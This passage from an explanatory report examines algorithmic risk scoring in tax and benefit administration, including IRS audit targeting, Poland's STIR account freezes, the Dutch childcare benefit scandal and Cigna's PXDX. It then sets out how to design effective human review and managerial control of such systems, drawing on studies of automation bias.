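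The researchers then simulated other ways of selecting claimants, keeping the number of audits the same but changing the target. They used data from nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which show errors on returns that the IRS would not normally have examined.

| How the simulation ranked claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, for comparison | 3.00% | 1.04% |
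| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total tax underreported | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total tax underreported | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Choosing audits to find overclaimed credits produces a gap much like the real one, while choosing them to find all underreported tax reverses it. Some claimants have substantial business incomes but report so little that they appear to qualify for the credit. These claimants owe the most and are disproportionately not Black. Ranking claimants only by overclaimed credits places them too low, because the credit is capped and most of what they owe is tax on hidden income. Black claimants more often claimed a child who did not qualify. One likely reason is that the rules can stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even one they help support.

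Whether the IRS ranks returns by dollars or by the chance of an error is a separate choice from which errors it counts. Elzayn and colleagues compared models that predict the dollars of credit overclaimed with models that predict the chance of an overclaim above a set amount, and found no evidence that this choice drives the gap. The gap reverses when the models count unreported income as well as credits.

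The target explains only part of the gap. With perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits, the gap would have been 1.08 percentage points, compared with the actual 1.96. Uneven prediction errors may account for some of the difference. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and these more often lack information about the father for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

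The IRS keeps its model confidential, so the simulations rely on the researchers' own version. The simulations also leave out some legitimate aims of auditing, such as deterring other taxpayers from cheating.

Cost is the strongest practical argument for the existing target. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. If the IRS instead targeted all underreported tax, the share of audits going to claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 per cent. With the same number of audits, it would find about $4,200 more per audit and spend only roughly $310 more. With the same budget, it could do only about a tenth as many audits and would probably find less in total. So whether the better target also raises more money depends on whether Congress funds the extra auditing.

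The IRS commissioner at the time, Werfel (2023), told members of Congress that the agency's internal work had confirmed the general findings. He promised substantially fewer postal audits of certain credits in the 2024 fiscal year. The agency had already changed how its risk score uses information about where children live, and it was testing two other selection methods. Werfel also planned to use money from a 2022 Act to shift enforcement towards wealthy people, complex partnerships and large corporations. By March 2025, Congress had cut that money from $79.4 billion to $37.6 billion, and TIGTA thought it was unclear whether the IRS could still carry out its plans to improve case selection.

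### Scoring without audit results

One way to avoid the selective labels problem is to train models without using past audits. TIGTA's May 2025 report examined IRS models for individuals, corporations and large partnerships that were trained this way. The IRS used current returns, with no indication of which were wrong. Such a model learns how the lines of a return usually relate and gives high scores to returns that depart from the pattern.

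This approach can find kinds of evasion that auditors have not yet looked for, and it does not copy the habits of earlier auditors. But an unusual return may be correct, as when someone has large medical costs in a single year. A common form of cheating, meanwhile, will look normal. Only audits can show how often unusual returns are wrong, so TIGTA recommended feeding audit results back into the models as they became available.

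The inspector general's more serious finding was that the IRS had no process for checking whether the models worked better than the methods they replaced, and could not readily show that they were improving its audits. IRS managers estimated that one model, which took over sorting individual returns, could bring in another $26.1 million in tax assessments a year by freeing 14 employees to conduct audits. But that gain comes from the extra auditors, so the IRS would get it even if the model chose returns no better than the employees had.

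To compare the two methods, the IRS could have had staff and software each choose some of the same year's audits, without telling the auditors which method had selected each case. The agency agreed to set up a plan for measuring the models' performance, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance.

### Do algorithms choose better than inspectors?

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, describes an experiment in Senegal in which tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The audits chosen by the algorithm detected less evasion relative to their cost, and inspectors were less likely to carry them out.

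Published versions of the paper give different sizes for the difference. One abstract of the World Bank edition reports that audits selected by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47 per cent less evasion. In the Centre for Economic Policy Research edition, Bachas and colleagues give figures of 18 points and 89 per cent, and add that the algorithm did not reduce corruption. The direction of the result is the same in both, but neither percentage is reliable enough to support a business case.

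An earlier account of the experiment, *How to target enforcement at scale*, reports that the inspectors chose larger firms on average, which may help explain their success because larger firms usually have more tax to evade. Inspectors may also know things that no database contains, such as which restaurant is always full but reports a poor year. *How To Target Enforcement* (2021) calls this soft information and contrasts it with the hope that data would reduce human error and make enforcement more accountable. If the evasion figures count audits that never took place, some of the shortfall also reflects which cases the inspectors were willing to pursue. The same may happen in any office that gives its auditors a list they distrust.

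In Italy, a simulation by Battaglini and colleagues produced a much more favourable result for software. Their data covered about 19 million returns from sole traders and 257,701 audits. If the tax agency had dropped the tenth of audits with the lowest predicted evasion, it would have missed only 3.1 per cent of the evasion it detected. The bottom 9 per cent of audits, ranked by predicted recovery, brought in less than the 1,700 euros that an audit costs.

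The researchers then replaced the dropped audits with others. Nobody knows what an audit would have found for most possible replacements. But the Italian agency has five years to examine a return, so they used returns that it had left unaudited for three years and audited later. The results depend heavily on the replacements.

| Replacement for the weakest tenth of audits | Change in evasion detected | Change in tax recovered |
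|---|---|---|
| Returns of average yield | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| Best-scoring returns among those audited later | +39% | +29% |
| Best-scoring returns of all, including those never audited | +83% | +65% |

The last row relies on the model's predictions for returns that nobody checked, and the researchers call it speculative. The middle row rests on real audit results, though only for returns that the agency eventually chose to audit. When the researchers allowed replacements only from the same income group, the gain in detection fell from 39 to 18 per cent, so some of the original gain came from moving audits between income groups.

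The agency would also have to choose between finding evasion and collecting the money, since the largest evaders are often the least likely to pay. Ranking cases by evasion produced the 39 per cent gain in detection but raised recovery by only 10 per cent. Ranking them by recovery raised recovery by 29 per cent and detection by 8 per cent. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) proposes a broader target for Pakistan, which combines the money an audit recovers at once, its effect on the tax that the person pays in later years and the audit's cost.

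In the Italian results, ordinary linear regression achieved a 31 per cent gain in detection, against 39 per cent for the random forest. This may be the most useful Italian result for an office that worries about explaining its choices, because an analyst can show which features raised a score in a linear model, although a model with 250 features is still not simple.

In the Senegal study, a risk-scoring formula using newly digitised records selected half the audit programme. In the Italian simulation, a model trained on a large archive of audits replaced only the weakest tenth of the officials' choices. An office with good records could start by letting inspectors draw up the list and then use a model to review the least promising cases. An office with poor records has less reason to expect a gain. Neither study shows whether a modern machine-learning model would beat experienced inspectors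 in a live trial. *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026) describes a newer experiment in Dakar, but it compares officials with an algorithm in assessing property tax, not in choosing audits.

### From a score to a frozen bank account

Some scores lead to much harsher measures than an audit. Since 2017, Poland has used a system called STIR to look for value-added tax fraud in businesses' bank records. According to the University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems*, the banks' clearing house calculates a risk score for each business, and the tax administration receives the scores every day. The administration can then freeze a firm's accounts for 72 hours and extend the freeze for up to three months. It can do this without telling the owner or the bank first, according to the research group AlgorithmWatch.

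The reason for acting first is that fraud can happen quickly. In some VAT frauds, a company collects the tax from its customers, moves the money abroad and disappears. If an audit begins two months later, the account will already be empty.

Officials decide whether to freeze the accounts of businesses that STIR flags, and they have used the power sparingly. *Poland Wields AI in the Battle Against VAT Fraud*, a blog post by the tax software company Vertex, reports that the system flagged almost 30,000 businesses as high-risk in 2018. The administration froze the accounts of 23, or about one in 1,300. Those accounts held 10.2 million złoty. The administration claimed to have prevented 132 million złoty of fraud, but that figure depends on its own estimate of what the firms would have done otherwise. It then used the power more, freezing 192 accounts belonging to 39 businesses in the first half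 of 2019.

Officials froze few accounts, which is reassuring, but they may not have frozen the right ones. An honest firm can go bankrupt after three months without access to its money, as Witczak and Valihura warn in arguing that freezes should be exceptional. Its owner will also struggle to contest the score, because the administration does not disclose how the system calculates it.

The invented model shows why a score alone cannot justify freezing an account. Even at its highest threshold, where precision is 75 per cent, it flags 1,960 people whose returns are not seriously wrong. Freezing all their accounts would do serious harm. Raising the threshold further would flag fewer of them, but would not show which of the people still flagged were honest. To judge that, an official needs evidence about the particular firm, such as invoices for goods that never existed. Polish law appears to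 require something similar. According to the law firm Dudkowiak's *Bank account blocking in Poland*, risk analysis alone is not enough for a freeze, and an extension requires a reasonable suspicion that the firm will fail to pay at least the equivalent of 10,000 euros.

Once an official has acted on a score, other officials may treat the action as evidence. Polish tax offices removed a company from the VAT register because its accounts were frozen and the freeze had been extended. VATupdate's *Blocked bank accounts alone not grounds for automatic VAT deregistration, court rules* (2025) reports that a court ruled the offices could not do this automatically and had to prove that the company had taken part in activities related to fraud. Courts in Łódź and Poznań had ruled similarly, though neither decision was final at the time. Without such a rule, a firm could lose its registration because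 of a freeze that began with a score, even if nobody had found new evidence since.

Prompting an audit can also have much the same effect as imposing a sanction. In the United States, the IRS conducts about two-thirds of its audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claimants before paying the refund, and it holds the money until the audit ends. A parent whom the software selects by mistake may wait months for several thousand dollars. The IRS audits the remaining third after paying them, which spares honest claimants the wait but makes improper payments harder to recover.

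## Designing the human review of single cases

When an office delays a refund or a benefit because of a score, it usually promises that a person will look at the case. This protects the taxpayer or claimant only if the reviewer can change the outcome, which depends on four conditions. Reviewers need information, including the reason for the flag and, ideally, something the software did not have. They need time to read it and the authority to overrule the system. Finally, disagreeing with the system must not leave them worse off than agreeing, whether through extra paperwork, missed targets or a bad appraisal.

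Philosophers and psychologists have arrived at a similar list. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes an account by Sterz and colleagues in which overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which a tired person may lack) and the motivation to do the job well. All four conditions are necessary, so an office cannot make up for a missing one just by giving its staff more time.

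### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the state's share at up to 96 per cent for low-income households and 33.3 per cent for high-income ones. Poorer parents therefore received the most and had the most to repay if something went wrong.

Paying first and checking later also attracted criminals. One group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, and collected benefits in their names. From 2011, political pressure pushed the benefits office, a branch of the tax administration, towards fighting fraud. In 2013 it began using a risk model. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) later examined the model in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

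The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre, and scored it from 0 to 1. An employee said that caseworkers received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. The office said that staff, in principle, checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below that. The aim was reasonable, since catching a mistake early spares a parent a large repayment at the end of the year.

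But the caseworker could not see which indicators had produced the score. If the main one had been, for example, a distance of 60 kilometres between home and childcare, a caseworker who knew this could have asked whether the parent worked near the centre and settled the matter in one phone call. Without the reason, the caseworker had only a file flagged as suspicious and could only look for anything wrong with it. Meanwhile, the office could hold back the payment and ask for documents. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked what was missing often got no answer.

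*Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration* (Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne, 2025) observes that the opacity of machine learning makes meaningful oversight hard, and that a prediction is not proof. A reviewer who sees only the prediction cannot distinguish it from proof.

### From a missing signature to a debt of thousands

The office could reclaim the whole benefit over any error in the file, such as a childcare contract the parent had not signed, or a parent's share of the fees that was paid late or incompletely. For example, a hypothetical family might have childcare costs of 10,500 euros, a benefit of 10,000 and a contribution of 500, of which they paid only 300. A proportionate correction would be about 200 euros, but the office could demand all 10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

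A second rule made the debt harder to repay. If the office had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than 3,000 euros, or had received more than 10,000 in a year, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and they lost the right to repay in instalments. Amnesty International reports that the office used the 3,000-euro threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

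Some parents lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke up. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the office reclaimed, offset or withheld more than 200,000 euros from one mother over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. The office seized part of her monthly pay of about 3,718 euros gross, leaving her with 1,359.

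The model caused only part of this harm. It selected some of the parents whom the office investigated, while others came under suspicion because of the childcare organisation they used. Even a caseworker who fully understood the score would have had to apply the all-or-nothing rule. Better information would have cleared some parents sooner and spared others a search for faults, but a parent with a shortfall of 200 euros could still have faced a disproportionate demand for 10,000.

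### Nationality in the model

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax administration said it had used this indicator since 2013, and the surviving records confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The director of the benefits office said that being a foreigner raised the estimated risk but could not produce a high score by itself. The model did not use a Dutch citizen's second nationality, although many accounts of the affair say it did.

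Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory. It reached the same conclusion about the office's use of nationality to search for organised fraud, and held that the office should not have kept Dutch citizens' second nationalities at all. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports the fine that followed. The office had removed the indicator from the model by then, because nationality no longer helped to predict errors when staff retrained the model in 2018.

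Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that the model reinforced the discrimination because it flagged foreigners more often and then learned from its own past results. Caseworkers could not easily notice this because they saw one file at a time and did not know that nationality had contributed to the selection of any of them. Outsiders had little more information. In July 2017 the tax administration told the data protection authority that it did not hold Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not select people for checks by nationality. In April 2019 the director conceded that this had been incorrect or incomplete.

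The National Ombudsman called the office's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, and the affair became a public scandal in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee described what had happened to the parents as an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

### Redress and its own review problem

Parents could apply for redress until the end of 2023. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a Dutch government statement from March, reports 69,000 applicants and just over 43,000 recognised victims. Each victim receives at least 30,000 euros. About 60 per cent received exactly that amount after their individual assessment, and the average was around 40,400 euros, according to the government's answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. By the end of 2025 the state had paid out more than 1.7 billion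 euros.

The government announced in February that it had finished the individual assessments. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026) adds that about 7,400 parents had objections pending to their assessments. Parents whose losses exceed the standard payment, for example because they lost a house or a job, can claim additional damages. Around 19,000 had done so by March, and 3,300 had received compensation. Another committee that works out each parent's actual losses had a queue of about 9,000 and would have needed 15 more years to clear it, so the government asked those parents to choose a quicker route with standard amounts. In September, Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that the foundation running one of the quicker routes handled about 300 claims a month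 and needed to handle at least 675 to make every entitled parent an offer by the end of 2027.

The state may also have compensated many people who were not victims. The newspaper NRC reported in June, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays the report and says that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings. If the figure is right, almost half of the recognised parents did not qualify, and together they received at least 600 million euros. Letting them keep the money is humane, but their claims delayed help for the parents who had suffered most. Deciding who deserves redress is also case review and needs the same staff and evidence.

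### Twenty minutes or six

An office can work out before launch whether its reviewers will have enough time for each case. The audit model with the medium threshold flagged 67,000 returns. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes 22,333 hours, or about 14 staff-years of 1,600 hours. If the office has four reviewers, they have 5 minutes and 44 seconds per case to open the file, read it, decide and record the result.

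Hiring ten more people would solve the problem. If the office can't afford them, it can raise the threshold. At the high threshold, the model flags 21,800 returns and the four reviewers have nearly 18 minutes for each, but the office misses 6,000 more wrong returns. Alternatively, it could keep all 67,000 flags and use most of them only to send a polite question, which does little harm if the flag is wrong. It should not give each case under six minutes and tell taxpayers that an official has examined their return.

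The American health insurer Cigna gave its doctors little time to review claims. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the investigative news organisation ProPublica, describes a system called PXDX that compared the treatment on a claim with the diagnosis. If the pair was not on Cigna's list of acceptable combinations, the system prepared a refusal and a company doctor signed it, usually in a batch with others. Over two months in 2022, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if each claim had received five minutes.

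Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was a simple sorting tool for matching codes, that it covered routine, low-cost procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because the patient had already had the treatment. A denial after treatment does less harm, but the patient still gets the bill. The timing also does not show that a doctor reviewed the claim. The signature implied a medical judgement, which nobody can make in a second. If the codes are enough to decide a claim, Cigna could have said openly that software makes the decision and told patients how to correct a code.

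Customers sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing among other things that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others go ahead, including claims based on that promise. The ruling decided only whether the complaint was legally adequate, so it does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

### When the reviewer may not say no

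In Australia's aged care system, human assessors have better information than the software. They meet the person, ask about falls, memory and washing, and enter the answers into the mandatory assessment tool. The tool then assigns one of eight levels of ongoing home support, worth roughly 11,000 to 78,000 dollars a year. The Senate has voted to change a rule that prevented assessors from overriding a result they thought was plainly too low. Under that rule, the person had to ask the department for an internal review.

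If assessors can change the level the tool sets, two people with the same needs may get different amounts because one assessor is generous, and assessors will find it hard to refuse a distressed family. But forbidding overrides hides the tool's mistakes. If assessors could record a different level and a reason, the department would soon learn that, say, the tool undervalued dementia in people who can still walk. Without overrides, the department hears only from people who have the energy to complain, and these are unlikely to include frail people living alone. A department worried about generosity could let assessors move the result by one level and require a colleague's agreement for anything more.

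Reviewers may also have the authority to change a score in only one direction. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, reports that council officers handling risk-scored benefit claims could raise a score but could not lower one that looked wrong. Suppose a model scores 100 claimants too high and another 100 too low, and officers notice half of the mistakes of each kind. They correct 50 of the low scores and none of the high ones, so the review makes the scores harsher on average even though every correction is right.

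### What disagreement costs the reviewer

A reviewer may have the file, the time and the formal power to override an algorithm, and still have good reasons not to. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported on naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth that managed rehabilitation after hospital stays and used an algorithm to predict how many days each patient would need. According to STAT, managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the prediction, and employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and did not decide coverage. Even if the tool was formally a guide, an employee who followed the target had almost no room to respond to the patient, because 1 per cent of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours.

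The Dutch tax administration created a similar pressure because it had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money from suspected fraudsters to cover its cost. A caseworker who correctly cleared a parent brought in no money.

Small frictions also discourage overrides. Suppose accepting a flag takes one click, while an override takes ten minutes because it requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval. For the reviewer with under six minutes a case, one override takes the time for nearly two other files. An office that wants reasons on record could ask for one sentence whichever way the reviewer decides. It could also count a correctly cleared taxpayer as finished work, just as it counts a confirmed error.

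### Do reviewers catch the errors?

An Indian tax officer assessed the income of KMG Wires at 279 million rupees, though the company had declared about 31 million, and cited three court rulings that did not exist. Nothing obvious prevented the officer from looking up the rulings, which would have taken minutes. The officer had also overlooked a supplier's reply that confirmed some of the disputed purchases. In October 2025 the Bombay High Court quashed the assessment and sent the case back for a new one. The judges warned officials to verify what a system produces before relying on it.

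One case cannot show how common this is, so researchers have tested reviewers in experiments. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands about a hypothetical decision on teachers' jobs. In the first, 605 people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment with 904 people gave the same result, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither a greater tendency to follow the algorithm nor an effect of stereotypes. It took place shortly after the childcare scandal, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination.

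These results are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that people do not defer more to machines than to other people. But they do not show that people examine advice well, since a reviewer who accepts bad advice equally often from a colleague and a computer will show no difference in such a test.

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that either discriminated by gender or was designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either kind of advice, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Making the advice fair did more to reduce gender bias than adding a human reviewer, though participants' own prejudices still affected their decisions. In interviews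 afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests first, and the Centre concluded that people need guidance on when to override the AI.

Training does not reliably solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with help from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the rest. The trial was small, but its participants were experts doing familiar work, and they could consult other sources.

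The design of the task matters too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling exercise. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions, as one would expect from the ten-minute override form. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors than people who liked it.

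Showing reviewers the reasons for a score may not be enough to keep them from relying on a wrong one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) compared simple explanations with designs that make people think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before revealing the AI's. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. Managers who choose a review screen by asking staff which one they prefer may therefore choose a less effective one.

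Evidence from other fields suggests that an office cannot count on a person and an AI together to do better than either would alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which the combination did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Losses appeared in decision tasks and in tasks where the AI was better than the people. Where people were better, the combination improved on both. The same review found that people with AI did better than people without it. If an office's reviewers don't know more than the model about the cases they see, they may cancel as many correct flags as false ones.

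### Ben Green's objection, and the call workers who noticed

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology and public policy researcher Ben Green, surveys 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight and reaches a more radical conclusion. Green argues that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. In his view, the policies therefore do harm, because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can buy a model that it would not run without human oversight, assign a caseworker to oversee it and blame the caseworker if something goes wrong.

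Green would keep human reviewers but reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then produce evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead. Wilson and colleagues criticise a related practice they call humanwashing, in which an organisation mentions a "human in the loop" without showing that the person has any effect.

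The best counter-evidence comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers take calls about possible neglect or abuse and decide whether the county should investigate. A tool gives them a risk score based on public records. For a time, a technical fault made it show wrong scores for some families, and nobody had told the workers. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

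This study deserves more weight than a survey with invented teachers, because the workers were handling real families' cases and the fault created a natural experiment. It does not refute Green, however. The call workers had the caller's account, which the tool lacked, and could look at much of the same administrative data. A Dutch caseworker had a score without reasons and a file to search for faults. The hotline shows that workers can reduce unfairness as well as error. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated that following the tool alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 per cent.

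Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable, and an office can meet it with a simple test. Before launch, it could mix 100 files that it knows the system has wrongly flagged into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they clear. A count of 85 would mean that reviewers catch most of the wrong flags, but if they clear only 15, the review will not help most wrongly flagged taxpayers, and the office should change the conditions of the review or stop claiming that people check the cases.

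### When a reviewer should be allowed to override

Reviewers can disagree with a recommendation too easily, as well as agree too easily. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, but managers remained free to choose. Employees hired after the test was introduced stayed in their jobs about 15 per cent longer. Managers who more often chose a yellow or red applicant over a green one hired employees who left sooner.

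On average, those managers' exceptions made the match worse, which suggests bias or misplaced confidence rather than knowledge that the test lacked. The study measured success mainly by how long people stayed, and a manager might have wanted other qualities, but the available output data showed no sign that the exceptions led to better work. A firm with such a test might benefit from limiting managers' discretion.

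The hotline workers and the hiring managers seem to support opposite conclusions about overrides because their situations differed. The workers responded to what a caller had told them, and the tool was wrong. The hiring test was mostly right, and many managers who overrode it probably relied on an impression from an interview. An override deserves more trust when the reviewer can name a fact that the system did not have. A tax office could apply this roughly as follows.

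| Why the reviewer disagrees | Example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| The system lacked a fact | The taxpayer shares the account with a sister | The reviewer alone, recording the fact |
| A record or calculation is wrong | An employer reported the same wages twice | The reviewer, who also alerts the staff who maintain the system |
| The reviewer weighs the same facts differently | The travel deduction seems normal for this trade | The reviewer, if it clears the taxpayer; two people, if it counts against them |
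| The reviewer has an impression | The taxpayer sounded evasive on the phone | Nobody, until there is evidence |

The two directions differ in the third row because an unfounded demand usually does more harm than a wrongly cleared return. If an override would release money that the office could never get back, as with a suspected false refund, that decision should require the second signature instead.

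Reviewers also need to know which cases to focus on. In workshops held by Faas and colleagues, small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt they did better when they concentrated on borderline marks or on the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make. If a tax office's matching software handles shared accounts badly but is nearly always right about wages, the office could tell its caseworkers this and let them spend less time on wages.

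A workable review for the taxpayer with the 690 demand might take 15 minutes. Before seeing the score, the caseworker opens the return and the bank's report and notes what could explain a difference of exactly half. The screen then shows the score and its two main reasons, the interest and the travel deduction. The caseworker phones the taxpayer, hears about the sister, asks for one document from the bank and cancels the interest part of the proposal with a one-sentence explanation. The caseworker leaves the travel deduction open and asks for receipts. The explanation about the sister should go to whoever maintains the matching rule, since managers can use a sudden fall in overrides as a warning only if reviewers record their overrides.

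## Keeping managers in charge of the system as a whole

Caseworkers can correct individual files, but changing a faulty rule is a manager's job. Automation makes that job bigger and removes many of the ways managers used to find out what was going wrong.

### From supervising clerks to running a system

A team leader in a benefit office might supervise 20 clerks, each of whom decides 30 claims a week. The leader reads 12 of the 600 decisions, or 2 per cent, and learns much more by talking to the clerks and taking calls from angry claimants. After automation, the office keeps four clerks and the software sends out 6,000 letters a week. If the leader still reads 12 files, they cover 0.2 per cent of the total, and the four clerks never see most of the rest.

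Managers now supervise fewer people and make fewer decisions, but each decision affects thousands of claimants. Someone has to decide which records the system may use, where to set the threshold, whether a supplier may install an update and how many errors are too many. Managers who rose through casework can usually tell a sound file from a bad one, but may not know what to ask an analyst who reports a precision of 75 per cent. The analyst may not know that many of the people flagged move house every year and never get their post.

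Contractors make it even harder to know what the system does. About 80 per cent of the IRS's AI uses in June 2025 involved some kind of contract, according to GAO. The IRS pays ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials told GAO that they had not known the company used AI to do this, so they could hardly have asked how often the AI turned away honest taxpayers.

An agency can also end up using a system for more than its approved purpose. The IRS built one model to help choose returns for research audits, and two other divisions now use it to choose returns for ordinary audits. GAO thought the IRS should list these uses separately so that it could weigh the risks of each. IRS officials disagreed because the uses had a similar goal. But the divisions deal with different taxpayers, and the model may rank some groups' returns less accurately than others.

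### What a manager must be able to approve, see and stop

| | Approve | See | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Each new source and the period it covers | How many records belong to the wrong person or period | A data feed that has changed without warning |
| Threshold | The cut-off and the number of people it will affect | Precision, missed cases and the backlog | New flags |
| Checks and staff | Any removal of a check, and who will carry out those that remain | Minutes per case, overrides and staff experience | New cases, if the planned staff don't arrive |
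| Contractors | Which changes a supplier may make alone | A log of changes, and whether the product contains AI | The service, with another way to do the work |
| People affected | Whether payments stop before the person can reply | Calls, complaints, reversals and the time it takes to restore a payment | Suspensions, including those already in force |

A manager who had to approve every change, even corrected spellings, would soon approve them all without reading them. A workable rule would send a change to the senior responsible owner if it affects who the system flags, what happens to those people before anyone hears their side, or how they can prove their case. The office also needs to plan for switching the software off. That alone would not repay people whose money the software has already stopped, so the office needs to know in advance how it would find them and pay them.

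### A pilot with experienced staff

Britain's child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25. HMRC, which pays it, checks eligibility when a parent first claims and may then hear nothing until the child turns 16. A family that moves abroad can keep receiving the money for years. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, describes how HMRC tried to find such families.

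In 2021 HMRC approached the Home Office, the interior ministry, which receives passengers' details from airlines before a flight. These details show who intended to fly, including people who cancelled at the last minute. Britain does not collect border-control data on departures. The Home Office warned HMRC that the travel data could not establish where anyone lived and could only be a starting point for enquiries.

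In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC set aside 79 of them for reasons such as a claimant's death. Experienced compliance staff then checked the rest against the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which British employers deduct tax from wages. This took some judgement, because a person can have a gap between jobs, draw a pension from a former employer, or live abroad while remaining a director of a British company. The staff found evidence of continuing work in Britain for 527 people, 12 per cent of the matches, and did not pursue them.

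HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, suspended their payments immediately and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain. It found 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other child benefit enquiries. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in wrong payments. It also estimated that a full programme would save £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the Treasury usually expects.

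The pilot's results were less reliable than they appeared. HMRC ended the payments of anyone who did not reply, so the ineligible group may include parents who were in Britain all along. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, the government counted only 933 of the 3,656 people as eligible and called nearly three-quarters non-compliant. By the time of the audit, the eligible group had grown to 1,411, probably in large part because of appeals. In autumn 2024, before the pilot finished, HMRC had used interim results to obtain Treasury funding for the rollout.

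### Three changes and no owner

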